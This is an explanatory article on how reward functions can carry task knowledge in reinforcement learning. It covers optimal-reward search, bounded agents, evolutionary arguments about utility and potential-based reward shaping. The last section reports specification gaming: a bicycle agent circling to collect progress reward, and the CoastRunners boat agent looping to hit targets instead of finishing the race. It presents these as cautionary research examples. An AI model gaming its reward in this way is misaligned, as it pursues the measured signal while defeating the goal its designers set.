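# Reward Functions as a Store of Task Knowledge, and What This Means for Specifying Objectives

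## What does it mean for a reward function to hold knowledge?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The program is the *agent*, everything it acts on is the *environment*, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step. Researchers have trained walking robots with a reward for forward motion, and maze-running robots with a penalty of 1 for every step before they get out. The natural reward for a chess program is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

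In these cases the reward function defines the task, but it can also contain knowledge about how to do it. A designer who knows which objects in a room are worth trying, or which squares lie on the way to the exit, can write that into the reward. An algorithm can also learn such a reward from experience. A new agent that trains on the reward then benefits from this knowledge, although nobody has shown it what to do. Researchers disagree about whether this is a good use of a reward function, which matters to anyone who has to specify an objective for a machine.

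### The parts of a learning agent

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines most of the terms that papers on the subject use. A toy example illustrates them. A robot stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger in cell 5. It has two buttons, Left and Right, and each press moves it one cell in that direction, except that pressing Left in cell 1 leaves it in place. The robot's cell is the *state*, which describes the situation fully enough that knowing earlier events would not help predict what comes next. A press is an *action*. An *episode* is one run from cell 1 to the charger, and an agent's *lifetime* is its whole training, usually many episodes. The designer wants the robot to reach the charger quickly, so the reward is 1 for the press that gets it there and 0 for every other press.

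The agent tries to maximise the *discounted return*, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with each one shrunk according to its delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the next action, R₂ is the reward for the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The fastest route from cell 1 takes four presses. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth press is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. This discount makes a quick route better than a slow one.

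A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. A *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy from there on. For the best policy in the corridor, the values of cells 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Many algorithms keep a table of *action values*, with one number for each action in each state. A *world model* predicts the next state and the reward for any action in any state, so the agent can plan a route before it moves.

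Reward rates what has just happened, while value estimates the reward still to come. Arriving in cell 4 earns no reward, but the cell has a value of 1 because it is next to the charger. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses the term *conflation* for a reward function that blends reward and value.

### What counts as a store

Policies, value functions and models all change with experience, so a learner's knowledge ordinarily ends up in them. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) call such components "loci" of knowledge, meaning structures that can receive knowledge, either from the agent's own learning or from its designer, and make it available for reuse. A plainer name is *knowledge store*. Their list also includes the features an agent uses to represent its state, and they propose adding the reward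 function, an idea they describe as unusual but not new.

On this definition, the corridor's reward of 1 at the charger is a borderline case, since it contains only the task. A reward function becomes an interesting store only when it contains something beyond the task, and explaining this clearly requires distinguishing two reward functions. The *true reward* expresses what the designer wants, and the *agent's reward* is what the agent learns from. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) made this distinction formal. In its framework, the designer judges an agent by its return under the true reward, but may choose any available reward for the agent to maximise. The agent's reward is then another adjustable setting, like a learning rate or a planning depth. Most research sets it equal to the true reward without comment, which Sorg and colleagues call "confounded"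 reward. Other papers call the true reward *extrinsic*, and use *intrinsic reward* for any reward meant to help the agent learn rather than to define its task.

"Hold knowledge" can have a measurable meaning. Zheng and colleagues start every lifetime with a random policy and pass only the reward function from one lifetime to the next. They score the reward function by the true reward the agent collects over its whole lifetime. If new agents that learn from some reward function collect more true reward than new agents that learn from the true reward itself, the difference has to come from something in that function.

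The knowledge in a reward function can come from a person, from an algorithm that uses data from many agents as they learn, or, more recently, from text. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that split long tasks into parts, describes language models that turn a goal stated in ordinary words into code for a reward function. It suggests they can do this because reward code for simulated robots is already on the internet.

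### One fact in four stores

A policy stores the fact that the charger lies to the right as "press Right in every cell". A value function stores it as the rising series 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1. A model stores it as the predictions that Right adds one to the cell number, Left subtracts one, and entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1. The designer can put it into the reward function by keeping the 1 for the charger, adding 0.1 for each press that ends one cell further right, and subtracting 0.1 for any other press.

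A robot that starts with the policy, the action values, or the model and time to plan reaches the charger in four presses on its first attempt. But a robot that has only the reward begins by pressing buttons at random and has to find out which one earns the 0.1.

Now suppose an engineer rewires the buttons, so that Right moves the robot left and Left moves it right.

The policy is worse than pressing buttons at random, which would get the robot to the charger after 20 presses on average. It drives the robot against the wall in cell 1 and keeps it there, so the robot never charges until further learning corrects the policy.

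How useful the value function remains depends on its form. The state values are still correct, because cell 4 is still one press from the charger, even if the button is different. They no longer show which button to press, but the robot can judge each press immediately by comparing the cell it left with the cell it reached. A table of action values, by contrast, now ranks the wrong button first in every cell. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) explains that a change in a few states can alter action values everywhere, because each value sums rewards along a whole future route. For example, if the original Right button failed in cell 4 alone, the old policy would never reach the charger, and its value would drop to 0 in all four cells.

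The model's predictions about movement are wrong too, though its entry for the charger is still right. If the model is a table with an entry for each cell and button, all eight entries are wrong and the robot has to correct them one by one. If it has a single rule for each button, the robot can correct it with a press or two, and planning then gives the new route immediately.

The reward doesn't need to change after the rewiring, because it isn't defined in terms of buttons. How quickly it helps depends on the learner. Suppose the robot uses Q-learning, an algorithm that nudges each action value toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It starts with every action value at zero, presses the button with the higher value, and breaks ties at random. A wrong press incurs a penalty of 0.1 and leaves the other button with the higher value, so during the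 first episode the robot errs at most once in each cell. It needs 7.5 presses on average in that episode and four in every later one. If the same learner gets only the true reward, it averages 20, 13, 8, 5 and 4 presses over the first five episodes, because each episode spreads the value of reaching the charger back by only one cell. These figures are the same before and after the rewiring.

Zheng and colleagues, who ran their own reversed-controls test in a small grid world, describe rewards as holding knowledge of *what* the agent should strive to do and policies as holding knowledge of *how* it should behave. Knowledge in a policy affects behaviour directly, while knowledge in a reward affects it only through learning. Knowledge in a reward is therefore slower to take effect, but it can also suit an agent with different controls or a different learning algorithm.

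Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour had reached a similar view earlier. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that even a slight change in the environment's noise level will probably make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

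That argument applies better to the true reward than to the extra 0.1. Suppose the buttons stay the same, but the charger moves to cell 1 and the robot starts in cell 5. A reward of 1 for reaching the charger is still correct. The model needs new entries for the charger, but its predictions about movement still hold. The extra reward, however, now subtracts 0.1 for every step toward the charger. So a reward that carries task knowledge still works after a change only if the change doesn't affect the fact the designer wrote into it.

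### Is the reward the right place?

One view, which Zheng and colleagues defend in a modest form, is that a reward function is a good store of knowledge. They say they do not aim to show that rewards are a better store than the alternatives, and that the best store probably depends on the kind of knowledge a task requires.

The opposing position is older and, at least in teaching, more familiar. Sutton and Barto write in the second edition of their textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, that the reward "is not the place to impart to the agent prior knowledge" of ways to reach the goal. In their example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because otherwise it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. In a footnote, they recommend putting such knowledge in the initial policy or the initial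 value function instead.

A later chapter shows how to follow the recommendation. The designer writes down a guess v₀(s) at the value of each state and lets the agent learn a correction on top of it:

estimated value of s = v₀(s) + learned correction for s

In the corridor, v₀ would be the series from 0.729 to 1, and the reward would stay at 1 for the charger and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto admit that such a guess will not always speed up learning. But experience can correct a bad guess about value, whereas a mistake in the reward changes what the agent maximises, and more training only makes the agent better at the wrong thing. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for each move to the right but forgets to penalise moves to the left. Going straight to the charger from cell 1 then has a return of about 2.45, while pacing between cells 1 and 2 forever has a return of about 2.63. The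 best policy under this reward therefore never charges the robot.

The textbook qualifies its famous sentence in its closing chapter, which says that an agent's goal should not always be the same as its designer's. This is because an agent with little time, computing power or information may get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one.

Part of the disagreement is about words, since both camps say that a reward should convey *what* and not *how* but define those terms differently. Zheng and colleagues use *what* for situations and *how* for actions, so "further right is better" counts as *what* because it is about cells and leaves the choice of buttons to the agent. Sutton and Barto distinguish ends from means. On their definition, rewarding the robot for reaching cell 3 counts as *how*, because nobody wants it there for its own sake. Since neither camp proposes rewarding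 button presses, the real dispute is over rewarding intermediate situations, which are worth reaching only because of where they lead.

Another part concerns what a reward is for. Paul de Font-Reaulx points out in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) that in the standard theory, the same number both updates the agent's estimates and is what the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx argues that these roles are separate in animals, and that the pleasure of food, for example, is evidence about what is valuable rather than the value itself. People who want to store knowledge in rewards are mostly thinking of the signal that updates estimates, while the textbook's warning is about what the agent maximises. In an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, a designer cannot change one without changing the other.

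The other stores have also improved since the textbook appeared. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews agents that acquire features, skills and exploration policies before they have seen any reward for the task. One such method, VISR, learns a repertoire of policies, then needs only brief exposure to a new task's reward to work out which of them to use. Such knowledge can shorten later learning from reward, and sometimes make it unnecessary. Anyone who argues for the reward as a store has to compare it with these methods as well as with a policy that breaks when the buttons change.

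The textbook's advice rests on a broader claim, the *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true. It treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of gambles between histories, and proves that a reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms. Four are the classical conditions for rational choice under risk, such as the absence of cycles. The fifth fixes how much a preference between two histories shrinks when the same step is placed in front of both. Some natural goals violate these axioms. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no scalar reward of this kind can express certain tasks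 that involve several objectives or an aversion to risk.

The reward hypothesis is about whether a reward can express a goal, and it could be true even if rewards were a poor way to give hints about how to reach that goal. Still, work on both questions uses rewards that depend on the agent's history. Bowling and colleagues show that, with only the four classical axioms, a suitable reward still exists but may have to depend on the agent's entire history. Zheng and colleagues make their learned rewards depend on that history too, but they do so because what is worth trying next depends on what the agent has already tried.

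## Why can an agent do better with a reward that differs from its designer's goal?

In simulations from 2009 and 2010 where the designer's goal was for agents to eat as much as possible, agents ate more when their reward also depended on things other than food, even though this gave them something else to pursue. In one case they ate several hundred times more than with a reward for eating alone. The extra rewards helped because the agents had the kind of limits that Sutton and Barto's closing chapter mentions. They learned slowly, saw only part of their surroundings or planned badly.

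### Choosing a reward by its results

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats the choice of a reward function as a search problem, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, developed the idea a year later. The researchers wanted to explain why monkeys will work for hours at mechanical puzzles that bring them no food, and why hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat. Evolution has probably made exploration rewarding in itself. Some psychologists suspected instead that animals learn to like such activities because food or safety tends to follow, but children explore too soon after birth to have learned that link, and the urge doesn't fade when nothing follows. The framework is meant to show why finding exploration rewarding would help an animal reproduce.

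It has four ingredients. A is an agent, with its learning algorithm and all its settings. R is the set of reward functions the agent could learn from. P is a probability distribution over environments. F is *fitness*, a number that rates a whole lifetime and plays the part of the true reward. The optimal reward function is then

r* = the r in R that maximises 𝔼[F(h)]

where h is the history of one lifetime, meaning everything the agent observes and does while it learns from r. The average 𝔼 runs over environments drawn from P and over the chance events within each lifetime. In practice, the researcher gives a candidate reward to a newborn agent, lets it learn in many environments, and records the average fitness. The candidate with the highest average wins.

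R always includes a *fitness-based reward*, which rewards only fitness. The best reward in R therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one. This is true by definition and is of little use to a designer, so the experiments had to establish how large the gain can be and what the best rewards look like.

The framework nests one search inside another. The outer search compares reward functions over many lifetimes, while the inner search is the ordinary learning that an agent does within a single lifetime. Only facts that hold in every environment can end up in the reward function. If a fact varies, a reward based on it, such as one for going to the north-east corner, would help in some lifetimes and hurt in others. The agent has to learn such facts afresh in each lifetime, and they go into its value function.

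The 2009 paper illustrates this with Hungry-Thirsty, a 6×6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and their positions change from one lifetime to the next. The agent gains one point of fitness for each step it isn't hungry. Water gives no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. So the outer search put the usefulness of drinking into the reward, and each agent learned for itself where the water was. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal; the best value was 0.04, and some rewards made agents avoid thirst so much that they ate too little.

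### Boxes: learning before there is anything to eat

The Boxes experiment uses the same grid, with boxes in two of its four corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat. The box is then fully open and the food is gone. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals. The agent runs Q-learning, as the robot in the corridor did, but sometimes acts at random.

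Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which assigned numbers between −1 and 1 to combinations of hunger and box status and ignored the agent's position. They ran each one with a range of learning and exploration rates and used its best result, so that unsuitable settings wouldn't make a reward function look worse than it was. In the *constant* condition, closed boxes held food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the *step* condition, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing the agent did during that half could raise its fitness.

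These are the winning rewards in the step condition:

| Situation | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward encourages the agent to open boxes by penalizing it less when it does. A hungry agent loses 0.05 on almost every step, but only 0.01 when it has opened a box. That difference is enough for it to spend the foodless half of its life learning where the boxes are and how to get to them, so when food appears at step 10,000, it starts eating at nearly its full rate. Under the fitness-based reward, the agent loses 0.01 on every step of the first half whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer any action and starts learning about boxes only when the food arrives. In the constant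 condition, the agent instead received a positive reward for a half-open box, 0.2 if the other box was open and 0.1 if it was closed.

The best reward also led to a better routine. Agents with it ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the trip between boxes averages fewer than ten, so running is better than waiting. But Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to make this true. Boxes is therefore good evidence that such an advantage can exist, but it doesn't show how common the advantage is.

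Even the fitness-based reward in the table contains a hint, because it gives −0.01 for hunger where a designer would naturally write 0. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in this world, but it changes how the agent learns. Action values start near zero, so each penalty makes the untried actions look better, as it did for the robot in the corridor. In Hungry-Thirsty, fitness-based rewards that gave exactly 0 for hunger did very badly, presumably because they didn't encourage the agent to try new actions in this way.

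Many of the 54,000 rewards were harmful. With some, agents kept both boxes open for more of the time than with the best reward, but rarely ate. Singh and colleagues therefore consider Sutton and Barto's warning against putting prior knowledge in the reward good advice for a designer who works by intuition. Their rewards came from a search that scored every candidate by meals eaten. The search simulated 200 lifetimes per candidate, or almost 11 million per condition, not counting the different learning settings.

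The winning agent was new, but its reward summarised millions of earlier lifetimes, which the agent with the fitness-based reward didn't have. The experiment shows that a reward function can carry such a summary, but it doesn't compare the reward with another store, such as initial action values found by an equally long search. Singh and colleagues suggest that initial values would fail in the step condition because the agent would gradually unlearn them during the 10,000 steps without food. They argue that the same applies to potential-based shaping, a kind of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged and has the same effect as setting initial values.

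### Foraging: why the planner got stuck

The Foraging experiment from the same paper uses an agent that plans. Its world is a 3×3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the far end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at random at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when they are in the same cell. It lives for 10,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats.

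The agent builds a world model by counting outcomes. If it has taken action a in state s ten times and landed in state s′ three times, it estimates the probability of that outcome at 0.3. Before every move, it works out the best plan according to this model, with no limit on how far ahead it looks. But it wrongly treats its current observation as the full state. The possible locations of the next worm depend on which corridors the agent has already checked, and it keeps no record of that.

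The candidate rewards had the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same observed state. The second term is 0 for an action it took one step ago, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (recency) | Mean worms per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
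| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The planner with the fitness-based reward did far worse than an agent that moved at random. At first the two behave alike, because the planner's model contains no food and all its options are tied. Then the planner stumbles on a worm and eats it. From then on, its model includes some chance of food at that corridor end and none anywhere else. But the worm has moved to another corridor, and no worm can return to the old spot until the agent has eaten somewhere else. The agent goes back, finds nothing and tries again. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of food, perhaps to one in ten and later to one in a thousand, but an estimate based on counts never reaches zero. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food. Returning to the old spot therefore always looks better than going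 anywhere else. The planner's mean of 1.086 fits an agent that usually eats one worm and then spends the rest of its life returning to the empty spot.

The recency term in the best reward makes a corridor the agent hasn't entered for a while more attractive than another visit to the same spot, so the agent goes through all three corridors even though its model still predicts food in the wrong place. Agents usually explore early on to gather information and can then stop, but this one has to explore all its life because the worm keeps moving. The weight on eating is only about a seventh of the weight on recency, but if it were zero, the agent would mostly ignore a worm in its own cell.

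### The advantage comes from the agent's limits

Sorg and colleagues generalised this to reward design, claiming that the best reward for an agent depends directly on the kind of limits the agent has. One of their tests repeated Foraging over 200,000 steps and added an agent that keeps track of where it has looked. The forgetful agent with the recency reward ate 74.5 worms per thousand steps, and the agent with the better memory ate 115.3. The recency reward thus made up about two thirds of the forgetful agent's shortfall, but removing the memory limit worked better.

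The benefit depends on how limited the agent is, as the robot in the five-cell corridor shows. Suppose the robot now has a perfect model and plans its route, but can look only a fixed number of presses ahead. If it sees no reward within that range, it presses a button at random. The table gives the average number of presses it needs to reach the charger, first with the true reward alone and then with the extra 0.1 for moving right and −0.1 for any other press.

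| Presses it can look ahead | True reward | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 13 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 or more | 4 | 4 |

A robot that can't plan at all gains nothing from the extra reward because it never takes that reward into account. A robot that can plan all the way from cell 1 to the charger gains nothing either. Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern in the worm world, with an agent that could see the worm at all times. They searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. Changing the reward made no difference at depth 0, helped most at intermediate depths, and stopped helping at depth 8, where the agent could plan far enough ahead to reach a worm from anywhere. In some cases, a better reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

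The advantage disappears for an agent that has correct beliefs about which environments are likely and can compute without limit. Call any complete rule for acting on what one has seen so far a *behaviour*, and let J(b) be the true reward that behaviour b earns on average. Given the true reward, this agent picks the behaviour b* with the highest J. A different reward leads it to some behaviour b′, and J(b′) can't exceed J(b*), so changing the reward can't help. A limited agent given the true reward may end up well below J(b*), which leaves room for a different reward to improve its behaviour. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unlimited agents gain nothing from a different reward, but for an agent this idealised, the claim follows from the definitions.

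The argument holds only if the agent has correct beliefs as well as unlimited time. Q-learning with the fitness-based reward would eventually find the best policy if it had endless experience in an unchanging, fully observable world. But fitness is measured over the agent's whole lifetime, including the early years when it is still learning. An agent with correct beliefs would know from the start that boxes hold food and that worms move, and it would explore exactly as much as was worthwhile.

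So the best reward for a task depends on which agent will learn from it. In two more experiments that support this, Sorg and colleagues put the same planning agent in worlds that its model couldn't represent properly. In Dark Room, the shortest way to the worm led through two dark cells that the agent couldn't tell apart. With the true reward, it kept going in and out on the same side, because its model predicted it would sometimes come out on the other. In Windy, a fan blew it back whenever it tried to go straight to the worm. The best rewards in both worlds included a large penalty for being in places where the model's recent predictions had been wrong, and the agents learned to go around those places.

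| World | True reward | Best reward found | Best reward from the other world | Best route around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 13.8 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 90.3 |
| Windy | 33.5 | 80.6 | 78.2 | 82.6 |

The figures are worms per thousand steps. Each reward worked almost as well in the other world, presumably because both worlds had the same agent, with the same weakness. This result is only suggestive because it comes from two tiny worlds, and Sorg and colleagues call it preliminary.

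They also tried Acrobot, a task they hadn't built themselves, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip above a line. The true reward counts the time this takes. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every resolution of the value function except the coarsest. From many starting points, improving the reward helped more than refining the resolution.

As agents improve, a reward that differs from the designer's goal helps them less, and one designed for a weak agent can make a stronger agent do worse. An agent with perfect memory, given the Foraging reward that worked best for the forgetful agent, would still be rewarded mostly for doing things it hadn't done recently. It would pursue that goal more competently than the forgetful agent did, but it would eat fewer worms than it could if it were rewarded only for eating.

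### Why evolution might reward eating as well as having children

Economists reached a similar conclusion about people. Natural selection favours those who leave more descendants, so it is odd that people want food and sex for their own sake. Economists call the quantity a person maximises *utility*, which corresponds to the agent's reward here.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model a single decision, such as whether to eat something. If the individual accepts, it succeeds, meaning that it survives to reproduce, with probability p. If it refuses, it succeeds with probability q. It doesn't know p or q, but it gets a noisy signal about each and turns both signals into estimates with the same rule. Let δ be the estimated advantage of accepting, and Δ = p − q the real advantage. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of accepting has a utility of y, so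 the individual accepts when y + δ > 0. Selection favours the value of y that leads to the most successes, which satisfies

𝔼[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The individual should therefore be undecided exactly when the two options are actually equally good on average. If its estimates are already right in such cases, the best y is 0, because caring only about success is enough and a taste for eating would lead to mistakes. If eating is on average better than it looks when the individual is undecided, the best y is positive.

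In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the individual observes it perfectly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the signal about it is pure noise. The best y is 1/3. With y = 0, the individual succeeds 50% of the time, which is no better than always accepting. With y = 1/3, it succeeds 52.5% of the time, and if it knew the true q, it would reach 55.6%. As in Foraging, a better motive recovers part of the success lost to bad information.

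The result depends on the assumption that one rule has to process every signal. If evolution could give people the right rule for each kind of information, y would always be 0. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it can't, because tastes are much easier to change than knowledge. A mutation can make someone like carrots a little more, and selection will keep the change if it helps, however complicated the reason. To build in an understanding of vitamin A, evolution would have to search through far more possibilities. People can't work it out for themselves, since nobody has enough children to learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births. Improving the single rule doesn't solve the problem either, because when there are many situations like the example, each with its own q, any one rule makes y = 0 optimal for only one value of q.

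In the model, the best y depends on how badly the individual misjudges an act, and an important act doesn't need its own utility if people understand where it leads. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship. Only misjudgements in close decisions matter, because a small change in y can't affect any other decision. So it can be best to encourage an act that people overrate on average, if they underrate it when they are undecided.

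One fixed utility may not suit every setting, because people make different mistakes in different settings. A hunter may judge the dangers of today's hunt well but the risk of famine badly. If steak is very attractive, the hunter takes foolish risks to get it, but if it is only mildly attractive, the hunter may leave available meat uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels show that it can be better to combine a moderate liking for steak with discomfort at seeing a steak and not eating it. This combination improves decisions but also causes temptation and inner conflict.

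Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, point out that even people who process information well have too few children to learn from. Suppose option A leads to two children with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while option B leads to two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. Someone who tries each option once and commits to the better result, tossing a coin if they tie, will choose B a third of the time. Someone born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. On average, the experimenters have 14/9 children and those with the inborn preference have 15/9. If the trials carry no penalty and the two groups start out equal in size, the second group will be about twice as large after ten generations.

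Robson and Robalino argue that evolution gives individuals a utility, instead of fixing their behaviour, because individuals know things about their surroundings that change too fast for selection to track, such as where food is this season. In their model, evolution does best by building in how much each food is worth and letting individuals decide where to look. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, proved a related result for bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. A utility that reflects expected offspring, together with a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities, allows individuals to adapt quickly to any set of payoffs. Conversely, any rule that is optimal for all payoffs must behave as if it contained that utility.

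Both arguments assume that the work is divided as in the two nested searches, with stable facts stored in the reward and local ones left to learning. Both are therefore vulnerable if the link between the rewarded act and success does not last for many generations. Where food has become plentiful, for example, people still have the old appetite, and many struggle not to overeat.

### Evolving rewards and fitting them to the learner

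The 2009 experiments tried every candidate on a coarse grid of values, which is feasible only when a reward depends on two or three features. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used genetic programming, in which a population of small programs changes by mutation and recombination and the best ones survive. Each program was a reward function for Hungry-Thirsty. Given only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward beat the best of the 3,240 candidates on the grid because it wasn't limited to a few preset values. Adding the agent's coordinates as inputs improved the reward slightly. Adding two or four irrelevant random numbers slowed the search only a little, so it could evidently identify the relevant inputs. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, used gradient ascent to adjust the reward during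 the agent's lifetime.

In all these searches, a researcher defines fitness and picks the winners. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed that step. Their simulated animals lose energy over time and when they move, gain it by eating, and die of hunger or old age. Those with more energy reproduce more often. A newborn starts with a random policy and inherits only two numbers, its rewards for food and movement, with small mutations. After 300 to 400 generations, the food reward was positive in almost all the animals in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya expected the movement reward to become slightly negative, since moving uses energy, and in three runs it did. In the other two it became strongly positive. They suspect this gets newborns moving before they have ever eaten, although it wastes energy in adults that already know how to find food.

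In a smaller version of the world, where food was easy to find, the food reward stayed small and the movement reward showed no clear trend. We would expect this from the argument about limits, because if an animal does well whatever its reward is, selection has little effect on the reward.

Recent systems evolve rewards as computer code. In *R^2E* (2026), a language model receives two of the best reward functions so far and writes a new one that combines and varies their components. The model's instructions require each component to correspond to a clear behaviour, such as approaching the goal or avoiding collisions. *Habitats* (2026) maintains a population of reward programs, each paired with the policy an agent learned from it. Each new program starts with an untrained policy, so only the rewards evolve. These programs can track what happened earlier in an episode, much as the recency term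 in Foraging did over a lifetime.

The designer still has to define success, because the outer search needs a fitness function. A mistake in that function would affect every reward the search produces. Animals have no designer, which raises the question of where their outer search comes from. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a formal account of goals therefore requires a formal account of the evolutionary process behind them.

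If the best reward depends on the learner, it should also change as the learner improves. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) developed a method in which a teacher observes the agent's current policy and keeps redesigning the reward to be as informative as possible for that policy. Agents that start with different policies therefore receive different rewards for the same task. The teacher must already know the optimal policy and its value function, so the method can't be used for tasks that nobody can yet do well. For those tasks, Devidze offers an alternative without a teacher, in which the agent designs its own reward as it learns and gives itself bonuses for exploring.

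## Can knowledge be added to a reward without changing which behaviour is best?

A designer who rewards progress hopes the agent will finish its task sooner. In two well-known cases, the agent kept collecting the progress reward instead of finishing.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned reward on the half of each circle where it drove towards the goal and lost none of it on the way back.

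OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. But the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

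In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the points for targets as a badly designed *shaping reward*, which is a reward for steps on the way to a task. This is fair if finishing the race is the true reward, but the agent's only reward was the game's own score, which included nothing for finishing.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this problem. The agent learns from R + F, where R is the true reward and F is the extra reward, but the designer judges it by R alone. To construct a safe F, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. A move from s to s′ then earns

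F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. An extra reward of this form is *potential-based*. The theorem is that a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. The potential can be any bounded function of the state, such as the distance to the goal or a designer's hunch.

To see why, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its extra rewards over T steps is

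[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, so only the two ends of the sum remain. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This amount depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns therefore stay the same, and, as Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

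### A loop with numbers

Suppose an agent starts at A and can move to B and then to C. From C it can either leave through an exit, which ends the episode and earns a true reward of 10, or go back to A. The discount factor is 0.9. One designer adds a plain bonus of 2 for each forward move. Another assigns potentials of 1, 2 and 3 to A, B and C, and 0 to the exit.

| Move | True reward | Plain bonus | Potential-based reward |
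|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B to C | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 | −2.1 |
| C to exit | 10 | 0 | −3 |

These are the returns for three ways of behaving:

| Behaviour | True reward only | With plain bonus | With potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the exit | 8.10 | 11.90 | 7.10 |
| Do one lap, then exit | 5.90 | 12.48 | 4.90 |
| Do laps forever | 0 | 14.02 | −1.00 |

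With the plain bonus, the agent does best by never leaving, as in the bicycle example. The potential-based reward also gives a bonus for each forward move, but it subtracts 2.1 for going back to A, which cancels the gain. Every return in the last column is exactly 1 lower than under the true reward, because A has a potential of 1.

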